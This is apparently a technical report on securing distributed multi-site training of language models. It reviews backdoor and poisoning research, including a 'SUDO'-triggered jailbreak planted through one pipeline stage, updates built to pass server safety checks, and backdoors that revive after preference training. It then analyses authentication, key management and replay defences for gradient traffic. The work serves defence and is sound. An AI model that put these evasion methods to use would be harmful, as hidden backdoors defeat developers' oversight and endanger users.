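Bagdasaryan and colleagues described the basic method, model replacement, for federated learning in 2018. A malicious participant trains a backdoored copy of the shared model on its own machines. The update it sends is the difference between that copy and the shared model. Because averaging would dilute this update, the participant multiplies it by roughly the number of participants, which brings the averaged model close to the backdoored copy. The same scaling lets one participant set a plain average to any value. The method works best late in training, when honest updates are small enough for the attacker to ignore.

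With four sites, the enlarged update is about four times as long as the plain one, so a limit on each update's length could catch it. Momentum also complicates the attack, because with DiLoCo's settings each averaged update eventually moves the weights by seven times its own length. This would carry the shared model well past the attacker's copy unless the attacker allowed for it.

Later attacks spread the change over many updates, so each update is short enough to pass a length limit and too small to make the loss jump. But the attacker has to keep its access for longer.

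### One malicious participant

In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that several participants train together by exchanging model updates. The models already refused harmful requests, and one participant tried to undo this. A server checked each participant's update and rejected any that lowered performance on ordinary tasks. It also sent harmful requests to each uploaded model to see whether the model answered them.

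These checks worked well against a simple attack. Tang and colleagues then made the harmful behavior depend on a trigger, trained the model to keep refusing without it, and limited changes that would hurt ordinary performance. In tests on three models, this version succeeded 80% of the time, and the checks detected it only 7% of the time.

Tang and colleagues report success rates of 74% to 93% on LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models in an online summary of the work, and more than 70% with "a few attackers" in a 2025 workshop version. They report detection below 5% in both. A single attacker's success rate should depend on how many honest participants dilute its update, so none of these figures applies directly to a run with four sites.

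The low detection rate applies to two checks that the attack was built to evade. Checking a model's answers fails because whoever runs the server doesn't know the trigger. Checking the updates themselves may work better. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found that lightweight classifiers can distinguish malicious participants' fine-tuning updates from honest ones. But all these checks require someone to receive each participant's update separately, which nobody does in a ring all-reduce.

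A central server makes such checks possible but is also a target. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious server that plants backdoors in question-answering models without any of the participants' data. The syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo has a similar position, and whoever controls it can send altered weights to every learner without needing a malicious update to survive averaging.

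### One stage of a pipeline

A participant in pipeline parallelism can change the weights of its own layers directly. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker who controls one stage of the pipeline can do. They split Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, into four stages of four layers each and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and had no access to the model's input or output text, according to *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by Gensyn, where Ersoy works.

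The attacker prepared the backdoor in advance on its own copy of the original model. It trained only the second stage, teaching the model to comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO" and to refuse those that didn't. It then recorded how the weights had changed and added that change to its stage in small portions during the real fine-tuning.

Without the attack, the fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of the harmful test prompts. Its unsafe responses to the other 20% were probably a side effect of fine-tuning on finance. With the attack and the trigger, it responded safely to only 6%. The validation loss was almost the same as in a clean run, so an operator who watched only the loss would have seen nothing wrong.

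Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model on safe responses, and the trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful prompts. In another run, the attacker added the whole change at once at the start of fine-tuning. The validation loss spiked, and the later safety training erased the backdoor. This supports spreading the change out, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the single addition also came earlier and honest training had more time to weaken it.

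The experiment had one participant per stage, so there was no honest copy of the second stage. In a run with several replicas, averaging with the honest copies would dilute the attacker's change. The attacker also knew the original weights and which layers it would hold. Ersoy and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker would know the weights, because a company that shares a model's layers with outsiders is probably using a public model. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer training a secret model across its own sites.

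### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The safety training in Ersoy and colleagues' test was mild, lasting 500 steps at a tenth of the learning rate they used for fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried more realistic training on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in which they had planted backdoors through the training data.

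Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refuses a harmful request. Altering 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. They then trained the models on human preferences between pairs of answers, using DPO or PPO, two standard methods. When the preference data was clean, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero in every model.

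However, altering 5% of the preference data for PPO revived a backdoor from the earlier fine-tuning in the larger models, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted it. The same alteration had little effect without an earlier backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor rather than removing it. Their DPO results are weaker evidence for this, because altering 1.5% of the DPO data gave a 92.8% success rate in the smallest model even without an earlier backdoor. They also found that a clean round of DPO before PPO prevented the revival.

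Whether a backdoor planted during fine-tuning survives depends largely on whether the attacker still has access in later stages. If the attacker has lost access by then, clean preference training would probably disable the backdoor, at least in models of this size.

### What someone on the link would need

Every attacker in these experiments either participated in training or had access to the training data. An attacker who controls only the connection between two sites would need three things to plant a backdoor through the updates.

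**Knowledge of the weights.** A change that plants a backdoor has to fit the model it goes into, so the attacker needs the model's weights. Participants already have them. An outsider has to get them, and could read them from unencrypted traffic in sharded data parallelism or Decoupled DiLoCo, which both send weights.

If only updates cross the link, a listener would have to know the starting weights and follow every update from then on. On one link of a four-site ring, the listener would see the finished totals for three quarters of the weights. For the last quarter, it would see the sum of three sites' contributions and have to estimate the fourth site's.

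Encryption stops both kinds of eavesdropping, but it doesn't help if the attacker has stolen a checkpoint or if the sites are fine-tuning a model whose weights are public. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the attacker computed its change only once, from the original weights, and the change still worked as fine-tuning went on. During pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, a change computed from old weights would probably soon be useless, because the weights start out random and shift far more.

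To tamper with the updates, the attacker has to work out which bytes belong to which weights and get the receiver to accept false values. Encryption hides the contents, but some schemes let an attacker alter a message it can't read, so the sites also need authentication.

To spread a backdoor over many updates, an attacker must control the link throughout and have computers that can run and train the model. A model of one trillion parameters would require a sizable cluster. With conventional data parallelism, the attacker would have to prepare each false update within seconds, unless it had computed the change in advance. DiLoCo allows more time, about 83 minutes between exchanges in the four-site example.

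Together, encryption and authentication limit an intruder on the link to delaying or blocking updates, so the intruder cannot plant a backdoor this way. A participant with valid keys can still do everything that Tang and colleagues' attacker did.

### When sites exchange text

In some kinds of reinforcement learning, sites exchange text instead of updates. Each site has its model write answers to problems, shares them, and trains on everyone's answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this setup with four participants, one of them malicious, using models of 1.5 billion parameters on math and coding problems.

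In one attack, the malicious participant added an irrelevant phrase to its otherwise correct math solutions. After about 40 rounds of training, nearly all of the honest models' answers contained the phrase. In another attack, more than half of the honest models' programs came to include a software library the attacker chose. These attacks work because the reward depends only on the format and the final result, so training also reinforces everything else in a correct answer.

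The planted behavior had no trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor. The result still matters for the link, because an outsider could replace unauthenticated answers without knowing the model's weights. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defenses against malicious participants. One checks how likely the model is to produce each answer, and the other uses a language model to judge the answers. The defenses stopped every attack except one that taught models to write needlessly long but correct answers.

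### Poisoned data can replace false gradients

An attacker who can alter a site's training data can corrupt its updates without tampering with them directly. The site computes its update correctly from the bad data and signs it with its own key, so authentication doesn't stop the attack. This raises the question of whether poisoned data can do everything that false gradients can.

False gradients can do at least as much as poisoned data. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that a malicious participant can always train on poisoned data and send the result.

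Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that data poisoning can be as powerful as sending false gradients under certain conditions, and vice versa. If a participant can steer the shared model to chosen target weights by sending false gradients that converge to a fixed value, then some poisoned dataset can bring the model arbitrarily close to the same target. The proof covers a form of federated learning in which each participant also keeps a personal model, and it requires that enough honest data would teach that model what the participant wants. It also requires the loss to be convex, which roughly means it has no separate local low points, and the losses of neural networks are not convex.

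Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, therefore tested the idea on small neural networks that sort images into ten classes. They chose a harmful gradient and searched for images that would produce something close to it. This is harder than sending the gradient itself, because each image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, whereas a gradient has one number for every weight.

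When 1% of the contributions were false gradients, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. The most effective poisoned images, modeled on an attack called "A Little Is Enough", came close to this with a simple optimizer, making three of four runs diverge at 1% of the data. With Adam, they only slowed training. In the worst case with 20% poisoned data, the network reached its best accuracy, 61.2%, in the 34th pass through the data, compared with 67.1% in the fourth pass without poison.

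Bouaziz and colleagues studied sabotage rather than backdoors. They gave the attacker the current weights and let it make new poison at every step, which is far more power than someone who slips files into a dataset has. The experiment shows that severe sabotage is possible even when updates are authenticated, though poisoned data was less effective than false gradients.

Backdoors need much less, and Sanderson and colleagues prepared their 90 altered examples in advance, without following the weights during training. For an attacker who wants a backdoor, getting bad examples into the data is probably easier than taking over an encrypted link. Data poisoning is also harder to prove. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a participant who poisons its own data can hand over the whole dataset and show that it did the computation correctly. Recomputing the update from that data would not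 reveal the poisoning.

### From small fine-tuning runs to frontier models

The case for concern is strongest for fine-tuning. When a company fine-tunes a large model across several sites, its setup resembles the experiments in the ways that matter most: the model already refuses harmful requests, the run is short, and the participants know the starting weights. One site in four also has far more influence on an average than one device among thousands in federated learning. The basic arithmetic does not require a small model, and Blagoev and colleagues report that their attack on shared answers also worked on models larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones in their main tests.

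The same experiments are much weaker evidence about pre-training. Ersoy and colleagues' fine-tuning run lasted 750 steps, while pre-training a frontier model takes far longer and gives honest updates much more time to overwrite a planted change. A model in pre-training also has no trained refusals to switch off, so the attacker would have to plant a change that survives later training in refusal and takes effect only afterward. Tang and colleagues and Ersoy and colleagues did not test this, because both started from models that already refused. Sanderson and colleagues leave the interaction between poisoned pre-training and poisoned post-training to future work.

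Model size adds further uncertainty. A one-trillion-parameter model is 125 times the size of the largest model Sanderson and colleagues tested, and a thousand times the size of Ersoy and colleagues' model. Larger models could be more or less vulnerable, but only the smallest model in the PPO experiments resisted the revived backdoor, which is a reason not to assume that larger models are safer.

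## Authenticating messages hop by hop and end to end

A valid authentication tag shows that whoever produced a message held a certain key. How much assurance this gives depends on who else holds the key and which devices handle the message without the tag's protection. The standard network protocols differ mainly on these two points. The sites also add their updates together along the way, and a tag made for one update is not valid for the sum. None of these protocols solves that problem.

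### Checksums, tags and signatures

A checksum is a short number that the sender computes from a message by a public rule and sends with it. If noise on the fiber flips a bit, the receiver's own result won't match the checksum, and the receiver requests the packet again. Checksums catch only accidental changes, because an attacker who alters a message can also recompute its checksum.

An authentication tag keeps outsiders from forging messages, but the receiver can still forge them because it holds the same key as the sender. If only sites 0 and 1 share a key, site 1 can verify that a tagged message came from site 0. It cannot prove this to site 2, because it could have created the message and tag itself.

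A digital signature does provide that proof, because the sender signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Signatures take far more computation than tags. At 1 terabit per second, a site sends about 30 million packets of 4,096 bytes every second, too many to sign one by one. Instead, the site can split its update into pieces, compute a hash of each piece, and sign the list of hashes once. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the piece changes. With pieces of one megabyte and hashes of 32 bytes, the list for a 2-terabyte update is only 64 megabytes.

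### How AES-GCM protects a packet

Fast networks mostly rely on AES-GCM, which both encrypts a message and computes its tag. AES is a cipher that scrambles blocks of 16 bytes under a secret key, and GCM is a method for applying it to longer messages. It works as follows:

1. The sender chooses a nonce, a number it has never used with this key before. The nonce is usually 12 bytes long and does not have to be secret.
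2. It joins the nonce to a counter that runs 2, 3, 4 and so on, and encrypts each combination with AES. The results form a stream of unpredictable bits.
3. It combines this stream with the data by XOR, which flips each data bit where the stream has a 1. The result is the ciphertext.
4. It computes a keyed hash of the ciphertext and of any headers that must stay readable. For each block, it XORs the block into a running value and multiplies the result by H, a secret number derived from the key.
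5. It encrypts the nonce with the counter set to 1 and XORs the result with the hash. This gives the 16-byte tag.
6. The receiver repeats steps 4 and 5 on what arrived. If its tag differs from the one in the packet, it drops the packet. Otherwise it regenerates the stream and recovers the data.

Without the tag, the encryption would leave gradients open to tampering. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, and the usual number formats store the sign of each value in a single bit. An attacker who knew only the packet layout and couldn't read any values could still flip every sign bit, turning the gradient g into −g.

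The method fails if a sender uses a nonce twice with the same key. Both packets then use the same stream, so an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the stream and get the XOR of the two messages. The two tags also reveal enough about H for an attacker to forge packets.

### Where protection begins and ends

A packet of gradients sent from an accelerator at site 0 to one at site 1 passes through the hosts, network cards, switches and gateways at both sites and the long-haul link between them.

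**MACsec** is mainly used to protect connections from port to port or hop to hop, though it can also cross a service provider's network, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*. If the operator turns it on for every link, the sender's network card encrypts the packet, and the first switch decrypts it, picks an outgoing port and encrypts it again for the next link. Every switch and gateway on the path therefore handles the gradients unprotected. If the operator uses MACsec only on the long-haul link, the cables inside both sites are exposed as well.

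**IPsec** protects traffic between two network addresses. If the addresses belong to the sites' gateways, the traffic is encrypted between the sites, but the gradients are still readable at the switches inside each site. If the addresses belong to the machines themselves, IPsec protects the whole path. However, IPsec with one key per pair of machines does not separate users of the same machine, and the NeVerMore attack exploited this weakness.

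Google developed PSP to address that limitation. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) explain in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* that Google's machines serve many tenants at once, so the company wanted a separate key for each connection. IPsec hardware would have had to store every key. At 256 bytes per entry in each direction, ten million connections need about 5 gigabytes, more than an ordinary network card can hold.

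A PSP card stores one master key instead. When a packet arrives, the card derives the key for that connection from the master key and an identifier in the packet header. The gradients stay protected along the whole path between the sending and receiving cards, and no switch or gateway needs a key.

**The Ultra Ethernet transport security sublayer (TSS)** covers the same stretch of the path. TSS is an optional part of Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI cluster networks published by the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025). It encrypts and authenticates packets with AES-GCM and treats all switches as untrusted. The consortium drew on PSP, IPsec, MACsec and the earlier sRDMA proposal. It intends TSS to prevent every documented attack on RDMA, but this is a design goal, not a test result.

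| Protection | Where it begins and ends | What handles the gradients unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec on the long-haul link | The two ports of that link | Hosts, cards, switches, gateways and all cables inside both sites |
| MACsec on every link | Each port and the next | Hosts, cards, switches and gateways |
| IPsec between gateways | The two gateways | Hosts, cards, switches, gateways and all cables inside both sites |
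| IPsec between machines | The two machines or their cards | Hosts, and cards that do the encryption |
| PSP or TSS | The two network cards | Hosts and cards |
| Signature by the training software | The two training programs | Hosts, and cards too unless the software also encrypts |

The signature in the last row protects integrity but not confidentiality. In every row, the accelerators and hosts handle plain numbers, so no protocol helps if the values were already wrong when the sender computed the tag. TSS also does not cover the connection between accelerator and card inside the machine. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, suggest combining TSS with TDISP, a standard for protecting traffic between a computer and its attached devices.

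It is uncertain whether TSS would cover the distance between sites. Hoefler and colleagues, who helped write the standard, designed it for links of 10 to 150 meters. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* includes networks "distributed over large distances" in TSS's scope, but it also promotes products that implement TSS, and it assigns long-haul links to MACsec. If a gateway ends the Ultra Ethernet connection and passes the data to another protocol, the gateway holds the gradients unprotected. The whole path is then only as safe as under hop-by-hop authentication, even though TSS works end to end within each site.

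Untrusted switches keep some influence under TSS. Switches must be able to mark packets to report congestion, so these marks are not authenticated. An overloaded switch may also cut off a packet's contents and tag and forward only the header, which prompts the sender to retransmit the packet. Because the header arrives without a tag, the consortium lets endpoints use it only to control their sending rate and detect losses, never to write data. A malicious switch can still slow the run down, but it cannot change the gradients this way.

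### What a group key proves

TSS sorts network cards into groups called secure domains. A central manager gives all members of a domain the same secret key. In "direct" mode, they use this key for every packet. In "cluster" mode, each sender has its own key. Receivers need that key to check the sender's packets, so every member can compute it from the shared key and the sender's identifier.

A valid tag in either mode therefore shows only that some member of the domain sent the packet. The header names a sender, and the tag protects that name from changes in transit, but any member could have written it. The consortium does not put it this way, but it states that processes within a domain have no security-level isolation from one another.

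The hardware makes up for part of this. Keys stay inside a trusted section of each card, where programs on the host cannot read them, and privileged software assigns the identifiers. Malicious training code at site 3 could therefore send bad updates only in its own card's name. But an attacker who extracted the shared key from one card could impersonate every card in the domain. The consortium's threat model excludes attacks from inside the trusted section.

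TSS has a third mode, for clients and servers, in which the server derives a different key for each client. Each client receives only its own key, so it cannot read other clients' traffic or forge their packets. This would suit Decoupled DiLoCo, because the syncer could tell the learners apart. The syncer could still forge a message from any learner, so its records would not prove to anyone else who sent what.

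PSP also avoids the problem, since the receiving card issues a separate key for each connection. The consortium decided against this because each sender would need to exchange and store a key for every connection, which becomes a burden in a cluster with very many endpoints. Storing keys for traffic between four sites takes much less memory, because in a ring each card sends only to partners at the next site.

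An operator using TSS could get a similar result by creating a separate domain for each pair of neighboring sites. A site that received a valid packet from outside would then know that the other site in the pair had sent it.

Smaller domains would also limit another kind of attack, one that could stall a run without altering it. After too many failed tag checks, a card must drop all packets in the domain and alert the manager, because each failure may be an attempt to guess a tag. An intruder on the link could read the domain's number in the packet header and inject packets with that number and random tags until the receiving card shut out the whole domain.

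### Managing nonces and keys at 1 terabit per second

TSS builds each nonce from the sender's identifier, a 16-bit epoch and a 48-bit packet counter. The identifier keeps two senders with the same key from using the same nonce. The counter goes up by one with each packet and must never wrap around while the key and epoch stay the same.

Restarts are dangerous because a card that loses power may also lose its counter, start again from zero and repeat its old nonces. The consortium therefore requires a restarted card to get a new epoch from the manager before it sends anything, unless it has stored its counter safely. PSP cards can take their nonces from a precise internal clock, but setting that clock back could also repeat a nonce.

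A key also needs replacing after enough use, because each packet encrypted under it slightly improves an attacker's odds. According to Hoefler and colleagues, the safe limit lies between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on whether the security model assumes one user or many. The original versions of MACsec and IPsec also need a new key when their 32-bit packet numbers run out. Both now have extended versions with 64-bit numbers.

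The table shows how quickly one of the four sites in the running example would reach these limits if it sent everything under one key in 4,096-byte packets. A site sends 3 terabytes, or about 732 million packets, in each ring all-reduce.

| Packets under one key | Time at a steady 1 Tb/s | Ring all-reduces |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁷, the strictest limit for TSS | 4.4 seconds | 0.18 |
| 2³², a 32-bit packet number | 141 seconds | 5.9 |
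| 2³⁴·⁵, the loosest limit for TSS | 13 minutes | 33 |
| 2⁴⁸, the whole TSS counter | 107 days | About 384,000 |

With DiLoCo, which exchanges updates only about every 83 minutes, a 32-bit packet number would run out after about eight hours. Under the strictest limit, a site would still have to change keys five times during a single exchange. Spreading the traffic over many cards helps only if each card has its own key. In direct mode, all the cards share one key, so their packets all count toward the same limit, but each card counts only its own. The operator would have to set each card's limit low enough to keep the total within the key's limit.

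TSS can automate frequent key changes. In cluster mode, the sender and receiver can use part of the packet counter to calculate the key, so both switch to a new key at the same packet without exchanging a message. The consortium gives an example in which the key changes about every 2³² packets, and a different setting would change it every 2²⁷.

To replace the shared key, the manager tells all members to install the new key beside the old one, and a bit in each packet indicates which key the sender used. After a transition period, every member stops accepting the old key. If one site lost contact with the manager during the transition, the other three would soon drop its packets, and a run that waits for every site would stall.

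The manager is an obvious target because it decides who joins the domain and gives them the key. Yet the consortium leaves authenticating new members and delivering keys to implementers, so a developer that buys cards with TSS would still have to build or buy a system that does both.

### What authentication costs

A 16-byte tag makes a 4,096-byte packet 0.4% longer. A 2-terabyte update fills about 488 million such packets, so the tags add 7.8 gigabytes. TSS also adds a header of 12 bytes, or 16 if it includes a separate sender identifier. With the longer header, tags and headers together add 15.6 gigabytes, which lengthens a 24-second ring all-reduce by less than 0.2 seconds.

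The overhead is higher if general-purpose processors do the computation. According to Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, encrypting and decrypting messages between programs in software took about 0.7% of Google's total processing power, and moving the work to network cards with PSP saved 0.5%. They also report that PSP tripled throughput for one-megabyte messages when combined with zero-copy networking, which avoids having the processor copy the data. This figure measures the combined benefit of the two techniques, so it doesn't show how fast the cards run with encryption compared with no protection.

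Speed claims for TSS hardware are less well supported. Semiconductor Engineering describes two circuit designs by Rambus, which sells such designs to chip makers, for rates of up to 1.6 terabits per second. That would be enough for one site's whole link in the running example, but it is a design rate, not one measured on a working card.

Authentication can add far more overhead on the much faster connections between GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* examined a setup that treats everything outside each GPU's package as untrusted, so at each step of the ring the sender must encrypt and tag the data and the receiver must check it. With four GPUs, a training iteration took about eight times as long on average. The link between two sites carries much less data per accelerator, so the encryption hardware has much less data to process.

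Extra delay hardly matters between sites either. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, so even if each card took ten microseconds to process a packet, it would add little to the total travel time.

### What operators use in 2026

Google provides the clearest public example of card-to-card protection between sites. By 2022 it had been encrypting traffic between its data centers for almost a decade, and Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh write that it uses PSP within and between those data centers. It uses IPsec for links to other companies' equipment. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh describe Google's traffic in general and do not mention training updates.

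Other operators can use PSP through Linux, but only for connections over TCP, the internet's ordinary transport protocol, whereas large clusters often send updates by RDMA. Both ends need a compatible network card, and programs must arrange the key exchange themselves. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, which sets out these limits, also describes an attack on connections that switch from plain TCP to PSP. An attacker on the path can shift the unprotected sequence numbers before the switch, so that the receiver never gets the first part of the protected data. The receiver would detect the loss if the protected data had to begin with an agreed message.

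Ultra Ethernet is newer; its consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 1.0.3, dated July 16, list only one clarification to the security sublayer. Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet* lists AMD's Pensando Pollara 400 network card as "Ultra Ethernet ready". TSS is optional, so this label does not establish that the card supports it or that any customer has turned it on.

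The IETF is also still developing IPsec. Its July draft *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026) proposes saving memory by deriving keys much as PSP does, and lists large computing clusters among the possible uses.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends using MACsec, IPsec and TSS together, because each protects a different part of the path. The layers are not equally valuable for gradients, because MACsec on the long-haul link stops someone who taps the fiber, but only protection between the cards or the training programs stops someone who controls a switch or a gateway. A developer that reports encrypted links between its sites has therefore not shown that its gradients are protected from a compromised switch or gateway.

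### Why a sum breaks end-to-end authentication

In a ring all-reduce, site 0 sends a chunk of its update to site 1 with a valid tag. Site 1 checks the tag and adds its own chunk. Site 0's tag does not match the new total, so site 1 replaces it with its own. Site 2 then receives g₀ + g₁ with a tag from site 1 only. Once site 3 has finished the total, nothing in the message shows that sites 0, 1 and 2 contributed to it.

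PSP and TSS do not prevent this. They protect each packet end to end between two network cards, but the update crosses several such connections and changes at each stop, so the update is authenticated hop by hop.

The same problem arises when network switches add the updates, as some can, including those with NVIDIA's SHARP technology. Each site then sends its update once and receives the total, so in the running example it sends 2 terabytes instead of 3. But under ordinary encryption, a switch needs the keys to read the updates before it can add them. This conflicts with the assumption behind TSS that switches are untrusted.

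Engineers can deal with this in three ways: trust every device that adds updates, send each update separately with its own signature, or use a homomorphic scheme, which lets a device compute on protected values without the key. HEAR (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) is a homomorphic encryption system built for all-reduce. Related mathematics can produce authentication tags that can be summed along with the data.

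| Method | Does it protect the integrity of each contribution? | Does it keep updates secret? | Sent per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag after each addition, in a ring | Yes, except from the sites that add | From the network, if encrypted | 3 TB |
| Separate signed updates | Yes, from everyone but the signer | Only with added encryption | 6 TB |
| Homomorphic encryption, with a switch that adds | No | Yes, even from the switch | About 2 TB |
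| Homomorphic tags, with a switch that adds | Yes, from anyone without the key | Only with added encryption | About 2 TB |

**Trusting each adding device.** In a ring, trusting each site to add correctly gives up less security than it seems to. A network adversary has no key, so it cannot alter the partial sums. A Byzantine site can alter the totals that pass through it, but it could already move a plain average as far as it liked by sending a false update of its own. The main loss is that length limits and robust aggregation become impossible, and nobody can establish afterward who corrupted a total. Summing in switches requires more trust, because it gives power over the result to devices that would otherwise only forward data.

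If each site signs its full update and sends it to the three others, every site can check all four signatures and compute the average itself. Nobody can alter another site's contribution undetected, and the sites can use any aggregation rule. Each site then sends 6 terabytes, which takes 48 seconds instead of 24. That would be a heavy burden on conventional data parallelism, but with DiLoCo the 48 seconds are about 1% of the 83 minutes between exchanges.

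A compromise keeps the traffic at 3 terabytes. Each of the four sites handles a quarter of the weights. The other three sign their updates for that quarter and send them directly to that site, which combines them with its own and sends back the result. That site can inspect each contribution, but the other three have to trust its result, which allows the aggregation attacks that Gorbunov and colleagues described.

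The simplest homomorphic encryption scheme hides each number by adding a secret number to it. To contribute an update xᵢ, site i computes a mask mᵢ from a secret key and the current step, then sends cᵢ = xᵢ + mᵢ, where the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, as on a clock face. The switch can't read the individual updates, but it can add the four messages to get the sum of the updates plus the sum of the masks. The sites have the key, so they can compute the masks and subtract them.

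This protects secrecy but not integrity. If the switch or someone on the link adds a number d to the total, the sites subtract the masks and get the true sum plus d, with no sign of tampering. An attacker can't easily reverse the average this way, because it doesn't know the average. But planting a backdoor may require only a fixed change to the weights, prepared in advance, like the one Ersoy and colleagues' attacker added in small portions. An attacker who knew the starting weights could add such a change to the masked total, and removing the masks would leave it intact.

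As in a ring, the sites also cannot inspect one another's updates, because they recover only the total.

**Homomorphic tags.** To make a tag survive addition, each site first converts its values to whole numbers. For a chunk x₁, …, xₘ, it computes

t = k₁x₁ + … + kₘxₘ + r,

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number p. All sites know the secret numbers k₁, …, kₘ. The number r is also secret, and is different for each site, step and chunk. The switch adds the four chunks and, separately, the four tags. A site that knows all the secrets can then compute what the total tag should be and compare.

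If an attacker adds d to the first value of the total, the tag has to grow by k₁d, and an attacker who doesn't know k₁ has one chance in p of guessing that amount. The check also fails if the switch leaves out a site or counts it twice, because the r values no longer add up to the expected sum.

This works only if the arithmetic is exact. Accelerators normally add gradients in floating-point formats, which round after each addition, and even a tiny rounding error would make a correct total fail the check. The sites would have to convert their updates to integers wide enough to hold the sum, which could mean sending more than the 16 bits per value in the running example.

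These tags are useful only when the device that does the adding has no key. In a ring, the sites do the adding, and each site knows the secrets, so it can compute a valid tag for a false total. Signature schemes with the same additive property could solve this problem, because a site can check a signature without being able to produce one. However, the usual constructions require a slow public-key calculation for roughly every value, and an update in the running example has a trillion values.

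## Replayed, delayed and reordered updates

An authentication tag stays valid as long as the receiver uses the same key. An attacker who records an update at step 1,000 can resend it at step 2,000, and the tag will still verify. The receiver therefore also has to check that the message is fresh, meaning that it belongs to the current step and has not already been accepted. Delay is harder to counter, because a late update is genuine in every other respect.

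### Sequence numbers and replay windows

To stop replays of single packets, the sender numbers them and includes the number under the tag. If packets always arrived in order, the receiver could refuse any number that was not higher than the last. Networks reorder packets, so receivers usually keep a sliding window:

1. The receiver remembers the highest number it has accepted, N, and which of the last W numbers up to N have arrived.
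2. If a new packet's number is above N and its tag is valid, the receiver accepts it and moves the window up.
3. If the number lies inside the window, has not arrived before and the tag is valid, the receiver accepts the packet and marks the number.
4. The receiver drops everything else, including all packets below the window, because it no longer knows whether they arrived.

The receiver must check a packet's authentication tag before it moves the replay window. Otherwise an attacker could send one forged packet with a huge sequence number, and the receiver would drop genuine packets whose numbers fall below the new window.

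The replay window must be at least as wide as the reordering. Ultra Ethernet makes reordering routine, because senders spread the packets of one message over many paths to balance the load. At the running example's 30 million packets per second, IPsec's usual window of 64 packets covers only 2.1 microseconds, in which light travels about 400 meters through fiber. If all packets shared one sequence of numbers, the receiver would drop genuine packets from any path more than about 400 meters longer than the others. A path 200 kilometers longer would need a window of about 30,000 packets.

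The record for such a window takes less than 4 kilobytes, which is little for a few connections but matters more in clusters where one card connects to very many others. Hoefler and colleagues therefore let an Ultra Ethernet receiver limit the range of packet numbers that a sender may have outstanding. Between sites 1,000 kilometers apart, a full link has about 300,000 packets in flight before the first acknowledgment returns, so a limit chosen for one building would leave the link mostly idle.

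### Which protocols reject replays

| Protocol | Does it reject replayed packets? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Only if the operator turns the check on | With a window above zero, it refuses packets older than the window but not recent duplicates |
| IPsec | Only if the receiver turns the check on | The usual window is too small for fast multipath links |
| PSP | No | It depends on the protocol it carries |
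| Ultra Ethernet with TSS | Yes, together with the packet delivery layer | One special mode may skip the filtering of duplicates |

Under the IETF's *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, which defines the packet format that IPsec uses for encryption, replay protection depends on the chosen options. An operator's statement that a link uses IPsec therefore doesn't show that the link rejects replays.

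Under Linux, PSP carries only TCP, which discards data it has already received. TCP numbers bytes with a 32-bit counter, which repeats after a third of a second at 100 gigabits per second. The receiver therefore also needs timestamps to tell old data from new. According to the Linux kernel documentation, operators usually replace the receiving card's master key daily, and applications should reconnect before the next replacement. A recorded packet therefore becomes useless within days. An operator who runs another protocol over PSP has to check how that protocol handles duplicates.

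In Ultra Ethernet, the risk arises at the start of a connection, when a receiver with no record of earlier traffic might accept any first packet number. Hoefler and colleagues describe two remedies. The receiver can choose a random starting number, which adds a round trip, or it can record where earlier connections ended and reject lower numbers. Encrypted connections must also close and reopen after two billion packets, before their numbers repeat. At the running example's full rate, a single connection would reach that limit in 66 seconds.

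The special mode in the table is for operations that have the same result no matter how many times the receiver repeats them, such as writing the same value to the same place. A training program reuses its buffers at every step, so a repeated write could overwrite a new gradient with an old one. Ultra Ethernet offers this mode only in its profile for scientific computing, not in its two AI profiles.

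### Tying an update to its place in the run

Packet numbers protect one connection, but they do not help if the training software accepts an old update after a restart, or if a gateway that holds the keys puts an old update into new packets. The sending program should therefore describe each update in a header and sign or tag the header together with the update's values. Each header field prevents a different substitution.

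| Field | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| Run | Insert an update from an earlier run that used the same key |
| Attempt, a counter that rises at every restart | Insert an update from before a restart, when the run passed through the same step |
| Step or round | Send an old update again |
| Site | Count one site's update as another's |
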